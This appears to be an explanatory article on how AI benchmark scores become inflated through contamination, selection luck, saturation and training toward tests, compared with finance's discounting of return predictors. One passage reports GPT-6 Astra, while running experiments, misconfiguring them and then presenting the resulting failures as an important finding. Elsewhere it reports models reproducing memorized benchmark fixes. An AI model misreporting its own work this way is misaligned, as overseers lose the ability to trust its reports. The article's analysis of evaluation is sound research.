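*Overtuning in Hyperparameter Optimization* (2025) cites theoretical work showing that overfitting through reuse is harder when each item has many possible answers. ImageNet, for example, has 1,000 classes, so knowing that one guess is wrong reveals very little about the right answer. The paper also examined automated searches for the best settings of a learning program. In about 60% of them, the final choice did at least as well on separate test data as any setting that had led earlier in the search. In the rest, an earlier leader did better than the final choice, which the paper calls overtuning.

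If every developer tunes a system on the same test set, all the scores may be too high while the gaps between them stay about right. But *On Hyperparameter Tuning on the Test Set* (2026) points out that no earlier study had isolated this case. Developers also seem unlikely to tune equally hard.

### New school-mathematics problems

A language model's training data may include the test questions and their answers, because it covers much of the public internet. The image studies largely avoided this problem because ImageNet systems learned from a fixed set of training images.

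*A Careful Examination of Large Language Model Performance on Grade School Arithmetic* (2024) tested for this with GSM1k, a set of over 1,000 new word problems modeled on GSM8K, a popular benchmark of school mathematics. People wrote the new problems without help from language models. The researchers checked that people could solve a similar share of the problems in each set and that the solutions took a similar number of steps.

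Some models scored much lower on the new problems. The largest drop was 13 points in the first version of the paper and 8 points in a later one. Several families of models, including Phi and Mistral, did worse on the new problems at almost every model size. The leading models of the time, from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, showed little or no drop. Models more likely to reproduce GSM8K problems word for word tended to drop further, which suggests that memorization was part of the reason. The relationship was far from perfect, with a squared rank correlation of 0.36.

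Unlike the rebuilt image tests, GSM1k changed some comparisons between systems. A model that led by 5 points on GSM8K and then lost 8 points would end up 3 points behind a rival that lost none. The leading models' stable scores suggest that the new problems weren't much harder, although a small increase in difficulty would have little effect on the score of a model that already solves nearly everything.

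### Why OpenAI stopped reporting SWE-bench Verified

The tasks in SWE-bench Verified come from public software projects, so their fixes are online. In February 2026, OpenAI announced in *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* that it had stopped reporting scores on the benchmark, and it recommended that other developers do the same. It cited faulty tests and contamination.

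To look for faulty tests, OpenAI audited 138 tasks that its o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 runs. At least six software engineers reviewed each task, and they found serious flaws in 59.4% of them. In one task, the automatic tests require a function called "get_annotation", but the task description never mentions that name, so a correct solution could fail.

Those 82 tasks make up about 16% of the benchmark. A system with no inside knowledge would fail most of them, so it probably wouldn't score much above 84%. The best published score had risen from 74.9% to 80.9% in six months. A system this close to the limit might gain more from remembering the original fixes than from programming better.

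There are signs that this happened. GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI considered almost impossible. One task required a parameter that the description didn't call for, and the model's written reasoning referred to the software release that introduced that parameter.

OpenAI then used GPT-5 to question GPT-5.2, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 and Google's Gemini 3 Flash about each task. OpenAI gave GPT-5 the solution and 15 turns to draw out whatever the other model had memorized. All three models could reproduce the original fix or exact details of the description for at least some tasks. Gemini 3 Flash did so for one task when given only the task's identification number.

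This is strong evidence of contamination, but it doesn't show how many points contamination added, because a model might remember a fix it could have worked out anyway. If all 31 of GPT-5.2's surprising successes came from memory, they would account for 6.2 points, about as much as six months of progress on the benchmark. But some of the 31 may have been good guesses, and memory could also have helped with ordinary tasks, so contamination could have added more or less than 6.2 points.

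OpenAI recommended a newer benchmark, SWE-bench Pro, after finding fewer and milder cases of contamination in it. It later withdrew the recommendation in *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*. Scores on the 731 public tasks had risen from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months, a gain far too large to be explained by luck in choosing among variants. But a new audit found that roughly 30% of the tasks were broken. An automated review with human oversight identified 200 broken tasks, and a separate group of engineers identified 249.

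Broken tasks can raise or lower a score. Some tests on SWE-bench Pro are so lenient that incomplete fixes pass. The engineers named this as the main fault in 9.4% of all tasks, which leaves about 25% with other faults, mainly tests that demand something the instructions don't mention. A model that scores 80.3% must have passed some of these tasks. It may have inferred the missing requirement from the surrounding code, which is a useful skill, or seen the solution, and the score alone doesn't show which.

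### Public tasks and held-out tasks

If a benchmark keeps its tasks private, developers can neither train on them nor adapt to them. Mercor, a company that supplies AI developers with training data and tests, extended GDPval, OpenAI's benchmark of professional work, with held-out tasks. The tasks cover 44 occupations. These five models lead its ranking:

| Model | Original public tasks | Held-out tasks | Drop, points |
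|---|---|---|---|
| Fable 5 | 78.6% | 65.3% | 13.3 |
| Opus 5 | 85.6% | 62.9% | 22.7 |
| Grok 4.6 | 86.0% | 61.8% | 24.2 |
| Opus 4.8 | 84.5% | 58.9% | 25.6 |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 85.2% | 57.8% | 27.4 |

On average, the five scores fell from 84.0% to 61.3%, a relative drop of 27%. Predictors' returns fell by almost the same proportion before publication, 26%, but this is a coincidence. Mercor's 27% is a share of the whole score, while a claim of progress concerns the difference between two scores.

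The differences between models changed much more. Grok 4.6 led Fable 5 by 7.4 points on the public tasks but trailed it by 3.5 on the held-out tasks. If the new tasks had been equally harder for every model, Fable 5 would not have moved from last of the five to first. The other four models may have been trained on the public tasks or very similar ones. The new tasks may also require skills in which Fable 5 is stronger, or the grading may have changed. Mercor's scores aren't enough to distinguish between these explanations. The five models are also the ones that scored highest on the held-out tasks, so the comparison may leave out models whose scores fell further.

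Question dates can help distinguish contamination from difficulty. Every model's training data end at a cutoff date, so a benchmark can use questions that appeared later. LiveBench regularly adds new questions for this reason. A model may still do worse on later questions because they are harder, but comparing two models with different cutoffs can rule this out. Suppose one model's training data end in January and another's in June. If the first does worse on questions from February onward and the second only from July onward, difficulty can't be the reason, because both answered the same questions.

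Researchers can also rewrite existing items, for example by changing the names and numbers in a mathematics problem. The solution method stays the same, so a large drop in accuracy would suggest that the model had memorized the original. This test works only if the new numbers don't make the arithmetic harder, and it won't detect a model that has memorized the method for that particular problem.

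### Two models that tied on an index but not at work

A gain can hold up on new items of the same type and still not carry over to other work. In November 2026, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 and OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra were roughly tied at the top of Epoch AI's *Epoch Capabilities Index*, which combines many benchmarks into a single scale. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, gave these two and four other models tasks from Epoch AI's work and graded the results by hand against the standard Epoch AI expects of its employees. Fable 5.2 averaged 82% and GPT-6.2 Astra 65%. None of the six models fully met the standard on any task.

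The small number of tasks is one reason for caution. The previous round, in October, used 11, according to Mantell and Stewart (2026) in *The Epoch Brief*. If the November round was about as large, and the difference between the two models had a standard deviation of 25 points across tasks, the standard error of the average difference would be about 7.5 points. A 17-point gap would then be about 2.3 standard errors. With a standard deviation of 40 points, the same gap would be about 1.4 standard errors. In October, the predecessors of the two models, Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, both scored 65%, according to Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) in *We tried to automate Epoch*.

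Even if the gap is real, it doesn't show that GPT-6.2 Astra's benchmark scores were inflated. Two models can have the same overall score on an index but be good at different things. In the earlier pair, for example, GPT-6 Astra led Fable 5.1 by 166 to 164 on the whole index but trailed by 164 to 167 on the software engineering benchmarks, according to Lee's *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*.

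Epoch AI's tasks also require abilities that few benchmarks measure. Hong and colleagues found that the models did better on clearly defined tasks, such as coding and data analysis, than on open-ended ones. In one pilot experiment, GPT-6 Astra gave the models it was testing too little room to answer, so 22% of the runs produced nothing. It then reported these failures as an important finding about the models. A benchmark with prepared questions wouldn't reveal this weakness, because someone else has already designed the experiment.

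Brand and Burnham (2026) make a similar point in *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?* about three benchmarks of professional work, including GDPval. They expect progress on these benchmarks to go along with real usefulness, but the tasks are so self-contained that a high score wouldn't mean a model could do the whole job. A company choosing between two models would therefore learn more from trying both on its own work than from correcting their benchmark scores for luck.

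Changes in the set of tasks can affect the trend too. Epoch AI removed a basic chart-making task after Fable 5.1 learned to produce an acceptable chart on most first tries. Removing tasks once models can do them makes the remaining set harder, so the average could stay at 65% from one round to the next even if models had improved somewhat.

### Which comparisons can separate the causes

A score can fall on new items because of luck in selection, contamination, harder items or a change in the ability being tested. The comparisons described so far differ in how many of these causes they can separate.

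| Comparison | Example | What a lower score on the new items could mean |
|---|---|---|
| Random division, with one part hidden | Kaggle | luck or adaptation to the public part |
| New items to the old specification | ImageNet, GSM1k | luck, contamination or harder items |
| Items from before and after the training cutoff, for models with different cutoffs | two models with cutoffs in January and June | mainly contamination, if each model's score falls at its own cutoff |
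| Different tasks | Epoch AI's own work | any of the four |

Comparing scores on two randomly divided parts of a test will not reveal contamination if the model has seen both parts in training, because both scores will be equally inflated. The split-half estimates in the previous section share this weakness. Questioning a model about the answers, as OpenAI did, detects contamination but does not measure its effect on the score.

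Combining methods can help separate the causes of a drop in score. Suppose the leading system loses 10 points on new items, while a second system with a similar original score, whose training data ended before the benchmark existed, loses 6. Nobody chose the second system for its score, so its loss is a reasonable estimate of how much harder the new items are. If the split-half estimate of the leader's luck is 1 point, the remaining 3 points probably come from contamination or repeated adaptation to the benchmark.

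The second system needs a similar original score because harder items lower some systems' scores more than others. On CIFAR-10, the early network lost 11 points and the best system only 2.9. Comparing against a much weaker system would therefore overstate how much harder the new items are and understate contamination. It also helps to give both sets of items to people, as the GSM1k researchers did, although the CIFAR-10 results show that items can be harder for AI systems without being harder for people.

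None of these studies supports an average discount comparable to finance's 26%. That figure is a share of the original return, so the AI equivalent would be the share of one system's gain over another that disappears on new items. On the rebuilt image benchmarks, the average gain measured in points didn't shrink, and in the Kaggle competitions it shrank very little. The loss on GSM1k depended on the model family, and Mercor's results include a lead that reversed. These results differ too much for an average to describe any of them.

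McLean and Pontiff could calculate an average because they could measure every predictor's later returns the same way as its original returns. A similar study of AI would start with a list of announced gains, compiled without regard to how well they held up, and retest both systems in each comparison on new items of equal difficulty.

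## How a benchmark differs from a market

Discounting AI gains the way finance researchers discount predictors assumes that a benchmark score behaves like a predictor's return. Both are averages of noisy observations, so choosing the best of many tries inflates both. But investors can change a predictor's return by trading on it, whereas a correct answer to a test question stays correct however many systems give it.

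### Trading on a predictor, training toward a benchmark

Suppose a predictor identifies a stock that sells for $100 and will be worth $110 in a year, a return of 10%. Investors who read about the predictor buy the stock and push its price up to $105. If the stock is still worth $110 at the end of the year, investors who bought at $105 earn only 4.8%. The forecast was correct, but the higher price cut the return by about half. Economists loosely call this arbitrage, and it is how McLean and Pontiff explain the further fall of 32% after publication.

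AI methods don't lose their effectiveness this way. The ARC Prize Foundation runs contests on two benchmarks of grid puzzles, ARC-AGI-1 and the harder ARC-AGI-2. Each puzzle gives a few examples of one colored grid turning into another, and the test taker must work out the rule and apply it to a new grid. Prize winners have to publish their code. The 2024 winners trained their model further on each new puzzle's examples before answering. Their system scored only 2.5% on ARC-AGI-2 (Chollet, Knoop and colleagues, 2025, *ARC-AGI-2*). Another team built on the published code and won the 2025 contest with 24% (Chollet, Knoop and colleagues, 2026, *ARC Prize 2025*). The second team's success did not lower the first team's score.

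A developer's lead over a rival, however, disappears once the rival adopts the same method. This is the closest thing in AI to arbitrage, but the developer's own system still works as well as before.

Publicity affects benchmarks differently, because developers can train systems toward them. The crudest way is to train on the test items. *Pitfalls of Evaluating Language Models with Open Benchmarks* (2025) describes an experiment with BART, T5 and GPT-2, which are small, old language models. After training on public test sets from the HELM-lite collection, the models beat the baseline scores on its leaderboard. When the researchers left out one test and trained models on the other nine, the models did much worse on the omitted test.

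Keeping the items private prevents this, but developers can still train on imitations. *ARC-AGI-3* (ARC Prize Foundation, 2026) explains how a developer could ask a model to write new puzzles in the style of the public ones and solve them, then check the solutions automatically and train the model on the reasoning behind the correct ones. Repeating this can produce millions of puzzles, enough that a private puzzle will probably resemble some of them.

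The Foundation believes that something like this has happened with ARC-AGI-1 and ARC-AGI-2, whether or not developers intended it. One piece of evidence is that Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think, given the puzzles as grids of numbers, called 3 green and 6 magenta in its reasoning. These are the benchmark's color codes, but the prompt mentioned neither the codes nor the benchmark. The model had almost certainly seen such puzzles in training, though it could have learned the codes from the public examples alone. In their report on the 2025 contest, Chollet and colleagues acknowledge that they can't measure how much this kind of familiarity raises scores.

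A gain from practice on similar puzzles is real for puzzles of that type but overstates the improvement in broader ability. Suppose training raises a system's score from 60% to 80% on grid puzzles but only from 60% to 65% on other reasoning problems. New grid puzzles would confirm the full 20-point gain because they follow the same specification as the old ones. Only a different kind of task would show that most of the gain doesn't carry over.

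Publicity makes results a poorer guide in both fields, but it affects different results. A predictor's published return overstates what the same predictor will earn later. An existing AI system's score remains as good a guide to that system, but the same score may indicate less general ability in systems built later. A correction for trading therefore applies to the old result and a correction for training toward the benchmark applies to new ones, and there is no reason to expect them to be the same size.

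### What "fixed" can mean

Finance researchers all work from one history of prices, which is at least as fixed as a benchmark's test questions, but the market that produces those prices changes. *Baselines for applying machine learning to investing*, an article in the trade publication Risk.net, contrasts markets with the natural sciences, "where the ground rules do not change". In another Risk.net article, *Quants warn over flaws in machine learning predictions*, a practitioner points out that market changes disrupt traditional strategies as well as machine learning.

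| | Return predictor | Benchmark |
|---|---|---|
| Data behind the original result | Past prices stay the same | Items stay the same until someone revises them |
| How to run the test | Researchers choose how to build the portfolio | Testers choose the software, prompts and settings |
| What the result describes | A market that keeps changing | A system that stays the same if someone saves a copy |

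Two scores on the same items may not be comparable, for the reason given in the second row of the table. *Lessons from the Trenches on Reproducible Evaluation of Language Models* (2024) found that researchers usually ran all but two of the popular benchmarks it examined, MMLU and MATH, differently from the original papers. Many of the benchmarks predate today's language models and have no official software for testing those models, so each team has to decide how to run the test. These decisions can change scores greatly, as when two settings nearly tripled GPT-5.6 Sol's score on the same ARC-AGI-3 games.

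An index can change while keeping the same name. GPT-6 Astra once scored 61 on the Intelligence Index, but Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026) puts it on par with a newer model that scored 57. The most likely explanation is that the tests in the index changed, so comparing a new model's score with the old 61 would understate its gain.

AI researchers can save a downloadable model and test the same system on new items years later. If it scores lower, a change in the system can't be the reason. Finance researchers can't test a predictor on new returns from the market of 1995, so they struggle to separate luck in the original sample from later changes in the market. AI researchers lose this advantage when a developer offers a model only through its own service and then withdraws it.

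### Saturation and replacement

A benchmark can also stop being useful because too many systems do well on it. Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues (2026), in *When AI Benchmarks Plateau*, call a benchmark saturated when it can no longer reliably distinguish the best systems and their scores are near its ceiling. They measure this with

saturation index = exp(−(gap ÷ standard error of the gap)²),

where the gap is the difference between the best score and the fifth best. The index is 1 if the top five systems are tied and approaches 0 as they spread out. Of 60 language benchmarks, 29 had an index of at least 0.7, which the researchers class as high.

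That count depends heavily on the researchers' unusual choice to replace the number of items in a benchmark with its square root, which keeps a few enormous benchmarks from dominating the results. A benchmark with 500 items counts as if it had about 22. Suppose the best system scores 80% and the fifth best 75%. With all 500 items, the standard error of the gap is 2.6 points and the index is 0.03, which is low. With 22 items, the standard error is 12.5 points and the index is 0.85. When the researchers used the full number of items, only 18% of the benchmarks stayed in the same category, out of five, but the order from most to least saturated hardly changed. The study is therefore better evidence about which benchmarks are more saturated than about how many are saturated.

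The share of saturated benchmarks rose from 43% among those less than two years old to 55% among those over five years old, though the trend was not statistically significant. Private test sets were no less saturated than public ones, but only four of the 60 were private. Larger benchmarks were less saturated, partly because the saturation formula uses the standard error, which shrinks as the number of items grows.

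Luck affects scores less as a benchmark becomes saturated. On 500 items, the standard error of a single score is 1.9 points at 75% but 1.0 at 95%, so a correction worked out for scores in the middle of the scale would be too large near the top. Saturation may simply mean that systems have mastered the task, but the benchmark is then of little use for comparing the best ones.

Designers then replace the benchmark. *BetterBench*, by Reuel, Hardy and colleagues, treats retirement as the last of five stages in a benchmark's life. By March 2026, leading systems scored above 96% on ARC-AGI-1, according to *The ARC of Progress towards AGI* (2026). That month, they scored below 1% on the newly released ARC-AGI-3. Less than six months later, GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% on ARC-AGI-3 in the standard setup, in a test that ARC Prize says cost $26,000.

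Choosing benchmark items that an existing model fails can exaggerate later gains. Suppose a model has an independent 30% chance of solving each of many candidate items on any attempt, and designers test it once and keep only the items it gets wrong. Its recorded score on the new benchmark is 0%, but it would score about 30% on a second run without any improvement. The selection makes the baseline too low, which is the winner's curse in reverse. Designers can correct this by running the old model again on the final items. ARC-AGI-2's designers reduced the risk by keeping only tasks that at least two people had solved, though they also wanted tasks that simple search programs would fail.

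### Which tests belong to one family

Correcting for the number of tries requires deciding which tries to count together. Harvey and colleagues counted predictors across a whole literature, because researchers had searched the same history of returns. The equivalent in AI is less clear. Akhtar and colleagues found 190 benchmarks in 61 reports from major developers. A developer that announces a gain on one of them could correct for the variants it tried, for the benchmarks it ran, or for all 190.

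The table below shows how much this matters. It uses the Bonferroni correction and assumes a benchmark of 500 items, with the two systems disagreeing on about 10% of them, so the standard error of the gain is 1.4 points.

| Tests counted together | Number | Threshold, in standard errors | Smallest gain that passes, points |
|---|---|---|---|
| One comparison planned in advance | 1 | 1.96 | 2.8 |
| Variants of one system | 10 | 2.81 | 4.0 |
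| All benchmarks in the developers' reports | 190 | 3.65 | 5.2 |
| As many tests as entries in the 2025 ARC Prize contest | 15,154 | 4.65 | 6.6 |

A 5-point gain would pass if the family consisted of ten variants but fail if it consisted of 190 benchmarks. A 10-point gain would pass in every row.

The best rule seems to be to count the tries from which someone chose the reported result, because the inflation comes from that choice. Benchmarks that had no influence on which model the developer released or which scores it announced don't count. If a developer ran 30 benchmarks and announced only the largest gain, all 30 count. For a headline about a new record, the count includes every entry that could have set the record. The same score can therefore need different corrections for different claims. The same problem arises in finance, where Harvey and colleagues' thresholds depended on whether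 they counted all 316 predictors or only 113.

It is also unclear whether to count tries on an old benchmark when discounting a gain on its replacement. Four major contests on ARC-AGI-1 used the same 100 private tasks, and Chollet and colleagues (2025) estimate that this disclosed about 10,000 scores, each of which could reveal a little about the hidden tasks. A system that did well on those tasks by luck has no such advantage on ARC-AGI-2's new private tasks, so the count of tries restarts at zero for this kind of luck. But methods suited specifically to grid puzzles carry over, because the format stayed the same. Finance researchers can't restart the count this way, because they can't replace the returns of past decades.

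### New evidence in weeks or in years

A strategy with a true Sharpe ratio of 0.6 needs about 11 years of returns to reach a t-statistic of 2.0. *A Backtesting Protocol in the Era of Machine Learning* (Arnott, Harvey and Markowitz, 2018) describes the shortage of data as a crucial limitation of machine learning in finance. AI researchers, by contrast, can often write new test items in weeks and test both systems on them at once. Measuring the gain directly in this way is better than using a formula that has to assume how many tries there were and how similar they were.

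For some abilities, new test items are easy to get. Researchers can test how well a language model predicts text by giving it recently published articles, and *Skywork* (2023) points out that they can quickly replace a test set if models have already seen it. But *Uncheatable Eval* (2026), which describes a benchmark of this type, warns that a recent publication date doesn't guarantee a clean test. For example, a new article may repeat old text.

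Good reasoning puzzles take much more work. ARC-AGI-2 was in development from late 2021 until early 2025. Its designers tested 407 people in 515 individual sessions to check how hard the tasks were. Participants earned $115 to $150 per session, plus $5 for every task solved, so these payments alone came to between $59,000 and $119,000. For ARC-AGI-3, the Foundation set up its own game studio. Each game began as a written concept and went through a prototype and tests with outside players. Programs also played up to a million random moves to check that nobody could win by luck after the introductory level.

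Testing can also make a benchmark's questions less useful for later tests, because researchers have to send them to the developer's servers if the model runs only there. ARC Prize therefore calls one set of 120 ARC-AGI-2 tasks "semi-private" and keeps another 120 for systems that run offline. ARC Prize says scores on the two sets should differ by less than 1 point if a system hasn't overfitted. But if a system scores about 85% on both, the standard error of the difference is 4.6 points, so only a gap of 9 points or more would be clear evidence of a problem.

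Outsiders often lack both the money to write good test items and access to the private ones. A formula can still help them estimate how much of a gain came from luck in choosing among the reported tries, but not how much came from training on imitations of the benchmark.

### Whether zero is a sensible starting point

Shrinkage moves a noisy result toward what one would have expected without it. Zero is a reasonable expectation for a return predictor, because many variables have nothing to do with future returns and competition among investors should eliminate many of the easy profits. It is a strange expectation for the gain from one generation of AI models to the next. The developer has usually spent more on computing, improved its training data and worked on known weaknesses, and it has little reason to release a model that did no better in internal tests.

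A more general version of the shrinkage formula allows for this:

best estimate = share kept × reported gain + (1 − share kept) × expected gain.

Suppose gains between earlier generations averaged 4 points, with a true standard deviation of 3, and the new measurement has a standard error of 2. The share kept is 3² ÷ (3² + 2²), or 69%.

| Reported gain | Best estimate if the expected gain is zero | Best estimate if it is 4 points |
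|---|---|---|
| 2 points | 1.4 | 2.6 |
| 8 points | 5.5 | 6.8 |

If the expected gain is 4 points, the best estimate for the small gain is higher than the reported number, so a rule that always lowers reported gains would move the estimate in the wrong direction.

Zero is still a sensible expected gain when comparing random seeds, or prompts that differ only slightly. Past gains are an imperfect guide to future gains because they may include luck or training toward the benchmark. A new generation of models also doesn't improve on every measure.

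### From 3% to 95.8% on ARC-AGI-2

The rise in ARC-AGI-2 scores, for example, is too large for sampling luck to explain. OpenAI's o3 scored 3.0% in May 2025, which is practically zero, since Chollet and colleagues consider any score below 5% to be mostly noise. In November 2026, GPT-6.2 Astra scored 95.8%, according to an ARC Prize result that Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) quotes in *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*.

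On 120 tasks, the standard error of the difference is about 2.4 points, so the 93-point gain is roughly 39 standard errors. Choosing among many tries makes little difference, because even the best of ten billion equally good systems would score only about 6.4 standard errors too high on average. The largest possible standard error for a score on 120 tasks is 4.6 points, so luck would add at most about 29 points.

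Repeated feedback is also an unlikely explanation, because it reveals little when each item has many possible answers. An ARC answer is an entire grid, and even a 10 by 10 grid with ten possible colors per cell can be filled in 10^100 ways.

Differences in setup probably explain part of the rise. Software from Poetiq increased Gemini 3 Pro's score from 31% to 54%, at a cost of $31 per task instead of $0.81. That 23-point gain is only a quarter of the rise from o3 to GPT-6.2 Astra.

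The contest results help rule out leaked tasks, because the final scores come from offline systems on tasks that no outside company has seen. According to Faisal, the best score rose from 24.03% in 2025 to 91.25% in 2026, and three other teams passed 85%. EconoTimes' *Chen's ARC-AGI System Records 91.25% in Offline Puzzle Test* (2026) also reports the winning score. *No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents* (Frieder, 2026) describes a system, built on a downloadable model, that scored 87.22% on the contest's public leaderboard, and credits many complementary design and training choices instead of one breakthrough.

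AI systems have clearly become far better at this type of puzzle. Training on imitations of the puzzles may have contributed, and the 2025 winners made heavy use of artificial puzzles. If so, the scores may overstate the systems' improvement on unfamiliar problems in general, but the gain on ARC-AGI-2 itself is still real. Skepticism about such gains can also go too far. The LessWrong post *arc agi 2 human baseline surpassed updated* reported a Gemini Deep Think score of 85%, which its writer had not expected to be possible, and predicted that no system would ever exceed 95%, a mark that GPT-6.2 Astra then passed by one task.

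In November 2026, Gemini 4 Carbon scored 60 on the Intelligence Index and Claude Opus 5.5 scored 59. If these scores are rounded, the actual gap could be anything from almost zero to almost 2 points. If two equally good systems disagreed on 10% of the items in a single 500-item benchmark, their scores would differ by a point or more about 48% of the time. The index combines several tests, so it may be less noisy, but a lead this small should still be reported with a standard error.

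McLean and Pontiff found a 26% decline in returns before publication, which might suggest taking 26% off both gains. That would remove 24 points from the ARC-AGI-2 rise, although luck explains almost none of it, and only a quarter of a point from the one-point lead, although luck could explain all of it.

### What needs a market and what doesn't

The best of ten noisy measurements is too high on average, whether they measure stock returns or test scores. This winner's curse requires only noise and choice, so it doesn't depend on a market and would occur even if nobody ever learned of the result. Corrections for the number of tries and the shrinkage formula therefore work for AI too, provided that the noise, the similarity between tries and the spread of true effects come from AI data. The 12% estimate of publication bias doesn't carry over, because it depends on how good finance researchers'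 published ideas were.

If McLean and Pontiff are right about its cause, the additional 32% decline can happen only in a market, because it depends on investors pushing up prices. The 26% decline before publication may also include the effect of some early trading, so AI researchers can't assume it measures only selection.

Developers can train toward a benchmark if they know what the test looks like, even without a price or a lucky result. This can raise the scores of every new system at once, including those tested only once. Finance research provides no estimate of the size of this effect, and researchers can't measure it by counting tries. They would have to compare gains on the benchmark with gains on different tasks meant to require the same ability.
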